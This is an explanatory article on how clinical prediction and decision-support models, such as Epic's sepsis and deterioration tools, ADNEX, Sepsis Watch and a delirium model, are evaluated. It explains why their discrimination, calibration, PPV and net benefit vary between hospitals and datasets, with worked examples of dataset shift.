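# Clinical decision-support models: why performance varies between datasets and whether combining models helps

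## What clinical prediction models do and how their performance is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a diagnosis, such as malignancy in an ovarian tumour, or of a future event, such as death in hospital or unplanned readmission. A decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician a prediction, alert or recommendation about a particular patient. Developers have worked on such tools since the 1970s, but the tools became more widely used when hospitals moved to electronic health records, from which a program can read vital signs and laboratory results directly. Epic Systems, whose record software had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, now supplies hospitals with models for sepsis, deterioration on the ward, readmission and missed appointments (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review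 and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

A model that performs well in one hospital often performs worse in another, and some researchers propose combining several models as a remedy. Whether that works depends on which measure of performance is used, since the same model can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

Tools also differ in method. A hand-written rule triggers an alert when measurements meet cut-offs that people have chosen. The children's alert in *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* requires at least three of five signs, such as a temperature below 36 °C or above 38.5 °C. A regression score gives each measurement a weight, estimated from past patients, and converts the weighted sum into a probability. A machine-learning model, such as a neural network or a large set of decision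 trees, can fit more complicated patterns, including those where the meaning of one measurement depends on several others. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply, such as a list of possible diagnoses from a doctor's notes. A product can change method between versions. Epic's first sepsis model, from 2018, was a regression score, and its 2022 successor is a set of decision trees (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

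### From patient record to alert

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they are started, so sepsis is an obvious target for prediction. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a tool that went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022.

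Every hour, software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medication from the electronic record. A neural network uses these data to score the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from those the network was trained on, perhaps because someone mistyped a value, the software outputs "indeterminate". Otherwise, it flags the patient if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. The developers set this threshold aiming to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In their earlier work, about one in five patients flagged at that threshold had sepsis.

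When a score passes the threshold, an alert appears the next time a nurse opens the patient's chart, along with the measurements that contributed most to the score. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify a physician immediately. The alert stays silent for 8 hours after the first answer and 12 hours after either of the others. Nurses chose to notify a physician in more than half of cases, and the physician decided what to do. The alert load was light, at 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse.

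In the five months after launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that Boussina and colleagues had projected from earlier months. They had no comparison group from the same period, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant fall, so the result is encouraging but cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the accompanying staff training and attention. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes a single-centre randomised trial with 598 emergency patients, in which a sepsis warning plus an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3.

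### Discrimination and calibration

The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

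*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as an example. ADNEX was tested on 894 women awaiting surgery, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Its AUROC was 0.91, which means that in 91% of randomly chosen pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, ADNEX gives the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour.

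The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Divide every ADNEX probability by 100 and it stays at 0.91, although even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would now seem to be at negligible risk. Calibration catches this kind of error. It is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the outcome. ADNEX did less well here. There were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities added up to, and a plot of predicted against observed risk showed underestimation across almost the whole range. Predictions can also be wrong in their spread, too close to 0 and 1 or too bunched in the middle, even when their average is right. (ADNEX's spread was about right.)

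Recalibration, which adjusts a model's predicted risks to match outcomes observed at a new site, can correct much of this. Simple recalibration does not change how patients are ranked by risk, so it cannot raise the AUROC.

Some tools give a score rather than a probability. The score from Epic's second sepsis model runs from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Each hospital has to decide which score should trigger an alert, and a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

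### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

A threshold divides patients into those the tool flags and those it does not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, and 414 of these had a malignant tumour. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 had a benign one. Its sensitivity was therefore 95% (414 of 434), its specificity 64% (296 of 460) and its PPV 72% (414 of 578). The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of unaffected patients flagged at every possible threshold.

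For the nurse or physician who receives an alert, PPV is the figure that matters most directly, since sensitivity and specificity both start from an outcome that nobody knows yet. But PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is. Take a tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and use it on 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals:

| | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
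| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 60 | 12 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 60/150 = 40% | 12/110 = 11% |

The tool is equally good at telling patients apart in both places. In the second hospital there are simply fewer cases to find and more healthy patients to flag by mistake. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

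where prevalence is the share of patients who have the outcome.

Real sepsis alerts tend to resemble the right-hand column. Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's second model silently in three hospitals around Boston, where sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. Sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6% and PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. PPV depended on specificity as well as prevalence. Among patients under 34, only 0.7% of stays involved sepsis, but the PPV was 23% because specificity was above 99%. Among those over 69, sepsis was ten times as common as in the younger group, but the PPV was only 14% because the tool flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis.

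The figures also depend on what counts as one prediction. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The results above count each hospital stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly count is arguably closer to what staff experience. Patel and colleagues say false alerts can lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and alert fatigue.

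### Net benefit

None of these measures settles whether using a model does more good than harm, since that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Net benefit puts the comparison into a single number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of true positives (flagged patients who have the outcome), FP is the number of false positives (flagged patients who do not), n is the total number of patients, and t is the risk threshold for acting.

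The weight t/(1 − t) follows from the threshold t. Suppose a doctor would do a biopsy at any cancer risk above 10% and is undecided at exactly 10%. Of ten patients at that risk, one has cancer and nine do not. If the doctor is undecided, he or she judges that the benefit of biopsy to the one equals the total harm to the nine. Each false positive therefore counts for one ninth of a true positive, which is what the formula gives at t = 0.1. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes such a doctor as considering a missed high-grade cancer "9 times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy". At a threshold of 40%, a false positive counts for two thirds of a true positive.

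For ADNEX at 10%, net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44. The unit is true positives per patient, so the model does as much good as finding 44 malignant tumours per 100 women with no false alarms. Giving every woman the more extensive operation meant for cancer has a net benefit of 0.43. Nearly half of these women had cancer, so that was already a reasonable policy. The model still improves on it. It would spare 296 women with benign tumours the bigger operation but miss 20 cancers, which at nine to one count as much as 180 unnecessary operations.

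A model is worth considering only if its net benefit is higher than that of both treating everyone and treating no one, which has a net benefit of zero. Poor calibration can push a model below either, however high its AUROC. The risk threshold used to calculate net benefit has to come from clinical judgement about harms. Clinicians in different countries gave the ADNEX researchers values from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues object to requiring a minimum sensitivity instead, because the same sensitivity can imply very different risk thresholds in different populations. The objection also applies to COMPOSER's 80% sensitivity target, which fixes the share of cases caught and lets the number of false alarms vary with the patients.

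The 2025 guidance *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* treats four items as essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. Practice falls well short of this standard. Studies of childhood appendicitis, for example, rely mainly on the AUROC and seldom report net benefit, according to *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*.

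### Internal, temporal and external validation

All of these numbers depend a good deal on which patients the model is tested on. Internal validation means testing a model on held-out patients from the dataset it was built from. In cross-validation, for example, researchers divide the dataset into parts, build the model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Internal validation exposes overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its own dataset, but it does not measure how well the model performs on patients elsewhere.

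Temporal validation tests a model on patients from the same hospital but from later (or earlier) years. External validation tests a finished model on patients from another hospital, region or database. Usage varies. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, class temporal validation as one form of external validation, while *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* rates it a weak test. The more the new patients differ from the old, the harder the test. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* adds domain validation, in which the patients are of a different kind, e.g. children where the original patients were adults. External validation assesses transportability, i.e. how well a model keeps its performance in a population it was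 not built from.

### Two claims about consistency

The statement that "no single model performs consistently" runs together two claims that need separate evidence.

A finished model can perform differently when it moves between sites. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, had an AUROC of about 0.80 in the company's own tests. Patel and colleagues list AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals at Yale New Haven.

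The other claim is that no learning algorithm (a procedure that builds models from data) ranks first on every dataset or task. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* compared several algorithms on ten prediction tasks. Boosted decision trees, which are built in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of those before it, came first on five. Logistic regression came first on two, and neural networks designed for time series came first on three. Boosted trees still had the best average rank, so the choice of algorithm was not arbitrary.

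A finished model's performance varies because patients, measurements and medical practice differ between places and change over time. The ranking of algorithms varies because each algorithm suits some patterns in data better than others, and it would vary even if every patient came from the same ward. These two problems may need different remedies. A hospital that adopts a model developed elsewhere might recalibrate it or refit it to local patients, while a team unsure which algorithm to use can try several on its own data or combine them. Combining algorithms trained only on one hospital's records does not by itself add information about another hospital.

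*From Disease‐Specific Models to Broad Clinical Utility*, a Perspective article, recommends a hybrid ensemble, which combines the outputs of several different learning algorithms. It also recommends testing the ensemble on independent groups of patients and explaining which inputs drive its predictions. The proposal is meant to address reliance on single algorithms and the difficulty of transferring models between clinical settings.

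## How much performance varies between hospitals

Hundreds of hospitals run the same Epic models, so researchers can compare how a finished model performs at different hospitals. Patel and colleagues searched for external validations of these models published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients and pooled the AUROCs for the five tools that at least two studies had tested.

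| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Lowest and highest result | Epic's own AUROC | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 | 97.2% |
| First sepsis model | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 | 99.7% |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 | 93.6% |
| End-of-life care index | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 | 96.9% |
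| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 | 98.6% |

The confidence interval estimates average performance across sites, so it does not predict how a model will perform at the next hospital. For the sepsis model, the interval runs from 0.61 to 0.70, but performance at five of the eleven sites fell outside it.

I² estimates what share of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. All five values are above 93%, and Patel and colleagues conclude that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it. That conclusion is sensible, but I² is a poor measure of how much performance varies between hospitals. In studies this large, chance adds very little variation, so I² is near 100% whether the sites differ by a lot or a little. It is about 97% for both the end-of-life index, where results range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the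 deterioration index, where the range is twice as wide.

Some of the extreme results come from unusual patients rather than unusual hospitals. The readmission model scored 0.51 among 467 people receiving antibiotics through a drip at home, but between 0.69 and 0.76 at the other six sites. The deterioration index had its lowest score, 0.63, among 500 patients with COVID-19. The end-of-life index, which estimates the risk of death within a year, scored 0.82 among people over 65 living in the community but only 0.71 and 0.73 among cancer patients. Comparisons between hospitals within one study are less affected by such differences between patients. For example, the readmission model scored 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76 at three hospitals around Duke University.

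Epic's own figures were higher than the pooled ones for all five tools. The difference is a negligible 0.01 for the deterioration index, 0.03 for readmission, 0.13 for the end-of-life index and 0.15 for missed appointments. For sepsis, Epic published only an interval, 0.76 to 0.83, and all eleven outside sites scored below it. Epic's figures also come from few sites, three for sepsis and one for readmission. A sixth tool, which predicts death in intensive care, has had only one outside test, at the Mayo Clinic, where it scored 0.89 against Epic's 0.90. Some of Epic's figures are therefore close to the outside results, but a hospital cannot know in advance which ones. Patel and colleagues add that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, in which case the true gaps are larger.

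### Epic's first sepsis model

Most of the data on the 2018 sepsis model come from Lyons and colleagues, who tested it in 2023 on about 807,000 patients at nine hospitals in one network. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's results by writing to Lyons and colleagues. The AUROCs were 0.54, 0.56, 0.60, 0.66, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72.

The model was close to useless at the hospitals at the bottom of this list. Chance cannot explain the spread, since no hospital's confidence interval was more than 0.03 wide. The model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of patients) and best at the two where it was least common (4% to 5%). Results from other validations of this model vary even more. Tuttle and colleagues cite a range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

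Even at the same institution, a model can have similar AUROCs in two studies but differ in how often its alerts are correct. Two earlier studies of the 2018 model at the University of Michigan, both using an alert threshold of 6, found AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.62, but 12% of flagged patients had sepsis in one study and 8% in the other.

### Epic's second sepsis model

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the 2022 model, while more than 100 organisations still used the earlier version. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. The data came from two large referral hospitals, one at the University of Michigan and one at Oregon Health & Science University, six academic and community hospitals at Emory Healthcare, and a safety-net hospital (one that takes patients whether or not they can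 pay) at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

In this prospective test, the new model scored patients as they were being treated and triggered the alerts that staff received, while the old model ran in the background without alerting staff. Each site had tuned the new model to its own past patients before switching it on, yet the results still differed considerably between hospitals.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
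|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, and its model flagged a much smaller share of patients without sepsis than Oregon's did. Its alerts were still less likely to be correct (a lower PPV), because sepsis was less than a third as common there. Michigan had the lowest AUROC and the lowest PPV. In 1,000 visits at Michigan, the model would correctly flag about 25 patients with sepsis and wrongly flag about 160 others. At MetroHealth, it would correctly flag about 11 and wrongly flag about 40.

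The 2022 model outperformed the 2018 model on the same patients at all four sites, on every measure and at every threshold. The 2018 model's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPVs from 7% to 14%. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst sites narrowed from 0.19 with the 2018 model to 0.10 with the 2022 model.

None of the four sites tested the new model untuned, so how much of this improvement came from local tuning is unknown. The Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied ran the untuned version. Its AUROC of 0.86, counting each stay once, falls in the middle of the range for the tuned versions. This suggests that the new algorithm accounts for some of the improvement, but the evidence comes from one health system, and the researchers used a slightly different definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry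 and colleagues, 2026) applied three common definitions to one locally trained model and 198,494 patient visits, and found that the model's measured performance varied substantially with the definition. Wong and colleagues used the same definition at all four sites, so the spread in their results has some other cause. They suspect that sepsis that begins after admission is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival.

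Michigan's sensitivity of 60% leaves out some patients. The researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available yet, because such scores are unreliable. They then had to exclude anyone who met the criteria for sepsis during that time, which removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls to about 42%. That may be too harsh, because some of them were probably so ill on arrival that staff didn't need an alert. But a hospital that is slow with blood counts will benefit less from the model than the model's AUROC suggests.

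A sepsis alert is also of little use if the doctor has already started treatment, so Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model flagged, the median alert came 1.4 hours before the clinicians at Emory suspected sepsis and 7.1 hours before those at Michigan did. Michigan had the longest warning, although the model ranked patients least accurately there.

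The study may overstate the model's performance. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders, which could make the prediction count as correct. A large effect is unlikely because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model went live. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### What happens when a hospital copies a threshold

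Each of the four thresholds in the table catches 60% of sepsis cases at its own hospital. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, patients with scores from 14 to 36 would no longer trigger an alert. Some of them would be about to develop sepsis, so sensitivity would drop below 60%. If Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more cases but also flag many more patients without sepsis. The software would not alert either hospital to the problem.

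According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of the model. Sensitivity at this threshold still varies between hospitals. It was 62% in Boston, and would be less than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites.

Each site had tuned the model separately, so a score of 30 comes from slightly different formulas in Ann Arbor and Atlanta. Tuning evidently did not put the scores on a common scale. To learn how well its own threshold works, a hospital has to count the cases caught and the false alerts produced at that threshold among its own patients.

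The end-of-life index performed very differently in two studies that Patel and colleagues compare, although both used a threshold of 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, the index flagged 63% of those who died and wrongly flagged 30% of those who survived. Among older people in the south-eastern United States, it flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who survived. Either result might be acceptable, because a clinic for advanced cancer may want to start conversations about end-of-life care with most of the patients who will need them, while a service covering 200,000 mostly healthy people has to limit how many it contacts. But if a service for the south-eastern group had chosen this threshold from the Stanford results, it would have expected to flag nearly two thirds of those who would die and would have flagged less than a quarter.

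### Alert burden

The PPVs of 13% to 26% count each visit once. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold, to find how many a hospital would have to deal with for each one followed by sepsis within a given time.

| Sepsis follows within | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| The rest of the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

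The right row depends on how the hospital uses the alert. If a nurse has to go to the bedside at once, 69 evaluations for one imminent case is a lot of work. If the alert only puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, four to eight evaluations per case is quite tolerable. These figures count scores rather than interruptions. With a new score every 15 minutes, a patient whose score stays high for three hours generates a dozen high scores, and most hospitals would not show a nurse all of them.

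The usual remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the number of alerts fell substantially at all four sites, but the share that were correct remained low. They still recommend silencing, together with team discussions or checks by a nurse to sort true alerts from false ones.

Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing alerts can make a model's predictions less accurate. In their Boston data, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay reached the threshold, compared with 2% to 3% afterwards. Many of the early alerts were false, and an eight-hour silence after a false alert can cover the hours in which sepsis begins. With silencing, the model's AUROC for each hourly prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is barely better than chance. Two hospitals with the same model, patients and threshold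 can therefore get different results because they silence alerts differently, and a validation study that ignores silencing may not measure the tool as hospitals use it. The finding does not mean that hospitals should let every alert through.

### Predicting response to antipsychotic drugs

Sepsis is hard to define and hospital records are untidy, but performance also varies between clinical trials, where researchers select the patients and take the same measurements from everyone. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud and colleagues, 2024) tested models that predict whether people with schizophrenia will improve on antipsychotic drugs, using data from five trials, as HealthITAnalytics reported. A model predicted outcomes with high accuracy in the trial it was built from but did no better than chance in the others. The researchers then built models from several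 trials at once, which should have made them more robust, but this did not improve the predictions either, according to the University of Cologne, where some of the team worked.

This failure is much more severe than any in the second Epic study, and its cause is disputed. Chekroud and colleagues thought the trials might be too different from one another. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, suggest instead that the models used too many predictors for the number of patients. This is plausible, because in an earlier analysis of five antipsychotic trials, Chekroud (2018), in *T107. WHY VALIDATION MATTERS*, used 125 predictors, from symptom scales to urine tests, for 1,511 patients. With only about 300 patients per trial, a model could pick up many patterns that are coincidental.

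At least one pair of models for the same task has held up better on new patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports one set of models built from 594 people with established schizophrenia and another built from 323 people in their first episode of psychosis, each tested on the other group. For remission of symptoms, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 50% is chance) was 62% to 69% in the group a model was built from and 64% to 66% in the other. It was still 65% when the models were cut down to eight or nine predictors. The models were not very accurate to begin with, but they lost almost no accuracy on new patients, which makes them more useful to a clinic than models whose excellent results don't hold up elsewhere.

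### Fifty studies from 17 specialties

In the broadest review, *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026) pooled 50 studies from 17 specialties. They found a sensitivity of 66%, a specificity of 82% and an area under the curve of only 0.652. Heterogeneity between studies was high, with I² at least 98.9% on every measure.

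The average of 0.652 is almost certainly too low. It is the plain mean of the 58 values in the "AUC" column of Waldock and colleagues' results, but 13 of those values, all from two studies, appear to be areas under a curve of PPV against sensitivity instead of AUROCs. On that measure, a useless model scores the prevalence of the outcome rather than 0.5, so a value near 0.1 can be respectable for a rare outcome. One listed model, which predicts bleeding in patients on blood thinners, has an AUROC of 0.824 and an "AUC" of 0.141. Without the 13 values, the average is about 0.79. Waldock and colleagues also complain that researchers use the terms "AUC" and "AUROC" inconsistently.

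The I² near 100% reflects real heterogeneity, but it indicates little about how much one model's performance would change between hospitals, which is what a hospital buying a model needs to know. The 50 studies cover tasks as different as predicting antibiotic resistance and judging shoulder replacements. Some of the 58 values come from older clinical scores used as comparators, and eight come from different neural networks tested on the same 459 patients. A more relevant finding is that only 16 of the 50 studies included any external validation. The published results of the other 34 don't show how their tools would perform elsewhere.

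### Models that kept their performance

Some models do perform well outside the hospital that developed them. Duke University Hospital developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network that estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it at Summa Health, a community health system. The data covered 205,005 visits to four emergency departments, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the sites, about half the spread of Epic's second model.

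The main difference was the move from a university hospital to community emergency departments, where sepsis may be easier to predict. In the Epic study, the model did best where most cases of sepsis began in the emergency department, and all of Summa's data came from emergency departments. False alerts remained common, with a PPV of only about 18% to 25% when averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Some of the researchers had also introduced Sepsis Watch at Duke, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence. Even so, Valan and colleagues provide good evidence that a sepsis model can rank patients well in hospitals far from where it was built.

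A second example is a model from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that estimates the risk of delirium, a state of acute confusion common in older hospital patients. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025) described it in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers later ran the model live, without retraining, at Mount Sinai Morningside, where its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.94 at the original hospital. The drop was small even though the model draws partly on the text of clinical notes, which staff in different hospitals write differently. The patients at Morningside were also about three years older, and the two groups differed in ethnicity, length of stay, the mix of surgical and medical cases, and how many already had dementia.

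PPV was higher at the new hospital (26% compared with 19%), although AUROC was slightly lower. After the model went live, staff detected delirium in 20% of Morningside patients, up from 9% before. Age cannot account for the rise, because the patients before the launch were somewhat older and delirium becomes more common with age. It is not known whether the extra diagnoses led to shorter stays or fewer complications. Both hospitals belong to the same health system, so this was an easier test than the one Sepsis Watch passed.

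## Why results change from one dataset to another

Epic's first sepsis model used the same formula at every hospital, yet it ranked patients fairly well at some and barely better than chance at others. The difference must come from the data. A dataset's joint distribution, P(X,Y), gives the probability of each combination of predictors X (age, blood pressure, diagnoses and so on) and outcome Y. It factors in two ways:

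P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Dataset shift is a difference in any of four distributions of the predictors (X) and the outcome (Y) between the data used to develop a model and the data a hospital applies it to. P(X) is the patient mix, and P(Y) is how common the outcome is. P(Y|X) is the risk for a patient with given predictors, which a prediction model tries to estimate. P(X|Y) is the distribution of predictors among patients with the outcome and among those without it.

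### Patient mix, outcome frequency and risk

*Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied 52,237 stays at four Boston hospitals. The hospitals belong to one health system and share databases, but their patients, readmission rates and risk factors differ.

The median age was 34 at McLean Hospital, which specialises in psychiatry, and 48 at Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH), a difference in P(X), or covariate shift. Covariate shift on its own does not make a correct model wrong, because a 48-year-old has the same risk at both hospitals even though one sees more of them. It lowers performance when the model was wrong about a group that was rare in the original data and is common in the new data.

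At MGH, 43% of stays were followed by another admission within 30 days, compared with 21% at Faulkner Hospital. If readmitted patients have the same characteristics at both hospitals, and so do patients who aren't readmitted, then the hospitals differ only in their readmission rate, P(Y). A tool developed at one hospital would then have the same sensitivity and specificity at the other, but its positive predictive value (PPV) would change and its predicted risks would be too high or too low.

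The relation between predictors and outcome, P(Y|X), also differed. Each extra day in hospital was associated with 1.3% higher odds of readmission at Brigham and Women's Hospital, but 1.9% lower odds at MGH. A stay ten days longer therefore corresponds to 14% higher odds at the Brigham and 17% lower odds at MGH. This kind of change, called concept shift, is the most damaging because a model that is right about a patient at the Brigham can be wrong about an identical patient at MGH.

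The changes seldom come singly. If P(Y|X) stays fixed and the patients get sicker, the outcome becomes more common too.

### How the AUROC can fall while a model stays correct

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at two clinics, each with 200 patients. At clinic A, half the patients have a true risk of 5% and half have a risk of 50%. At clinic B, half have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 30%. If every patient who has the outcome is paired with every patient who does not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk, with ties counted as half.

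| | Clinic A (5% and 50%) | Clinic B (20% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| With the outcome, lower-risk and higher-risk group | 5 and 50 | 20 and 30 |
| Without the outcome, lower-risk and higher-risk group | 95 and 50 | 80 and 70 |
| Pairs in the right order | 50 × 95 = 4,750 | 30 × 80 = 2,400 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 5 × 50 = 250 | 20 × 70 = 1,400 |
| Ties | 2,975 | 3,700 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.57 |

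The outcome is about equally common at the two clinics (27.5% and 25%), and every predicted risk is exactly right at both. The AUROC still falls from 0.78 to 0.57 at Clinic B because the patients there have more similar risks, which makes them harder to tell apart. Neither recalibrating the model nor retraining it on the same predictors would raise the figure.

Real models show the same pattern. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that estimate the chance of having a baby after in vitro fertilisation (IVF). One model had an AUROC of 0.799 among women with endometriosis and 0.628 among women with polycystic ovary syndrome. Shahzad and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to a narrower range of risk. A narrower range may also help explain why Epic's end-of-life index did worse among cancer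 patients than among older people in general.

A narrow range of risk and harder images can both lower a model's AUROC. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, found lower AUROCs among patients who already had a high probability of disease before the X-ray, and concluded that these patients' images are also harder to classify.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

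Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the direction of causation between predictors and outcome determines whether a change in patient mix affects a model's AUROC or its calibration. In prognosis, the predictors usually help cause the outcome, as age and cholesterol help cause a later heart attack. A specialist clinic may therefore see more patients with high cholesterol than a general practitioner does, which changes P(X), while the risk at a given age and cholesterol level, P(Y|X), stays the same. A model that is well calibrated in one setting stays well calibrated in the other, but its AUROC changes.

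Diagnosis usually means inferring a cause from its effects, because the disease produces the symptoms. A cardiac unit sees more heart attacks among patients with chest pain than a general practitioner does, but a heart attack produces much the same symptoms in either place. The prevalence of the disease, P(Y), therefore changes between the two settings, while the distribution of symptoms given the diagnosis, P(X|Y), does not. A model developed in one setting and used in the other will have the same AUROC, but its predicted probabilities will be miscalibrated.

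Van Amsterdam illustrates the diagnostic case with a simulated test whose result averages 1 in people with a disease and 0 in people without it, with the same spread in both groups. The test's AUROC is 0.76 however common the disease is. A result of 0.5, halfway between the averages, is equally likely in both groups, so a person with that result has a risk equal to the prevalence. This risk is 20% in the screening population and 50% in the hospital, but a model built on the screening data would predict 20% in both settings.

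Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 external validations of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The AUROCs of the prognostic models did vary more than those of the diagnostic models, but only 16 of the validations involved diagnostic models, so this is weak support. The theory also assumes that only the patient mix changes, and many models don't fit either type. A sepsis model typically combines causes of sepsis, such as other illnesses, with effects, such as fever, so a new patient mix can change both its AUROC and its calibration.

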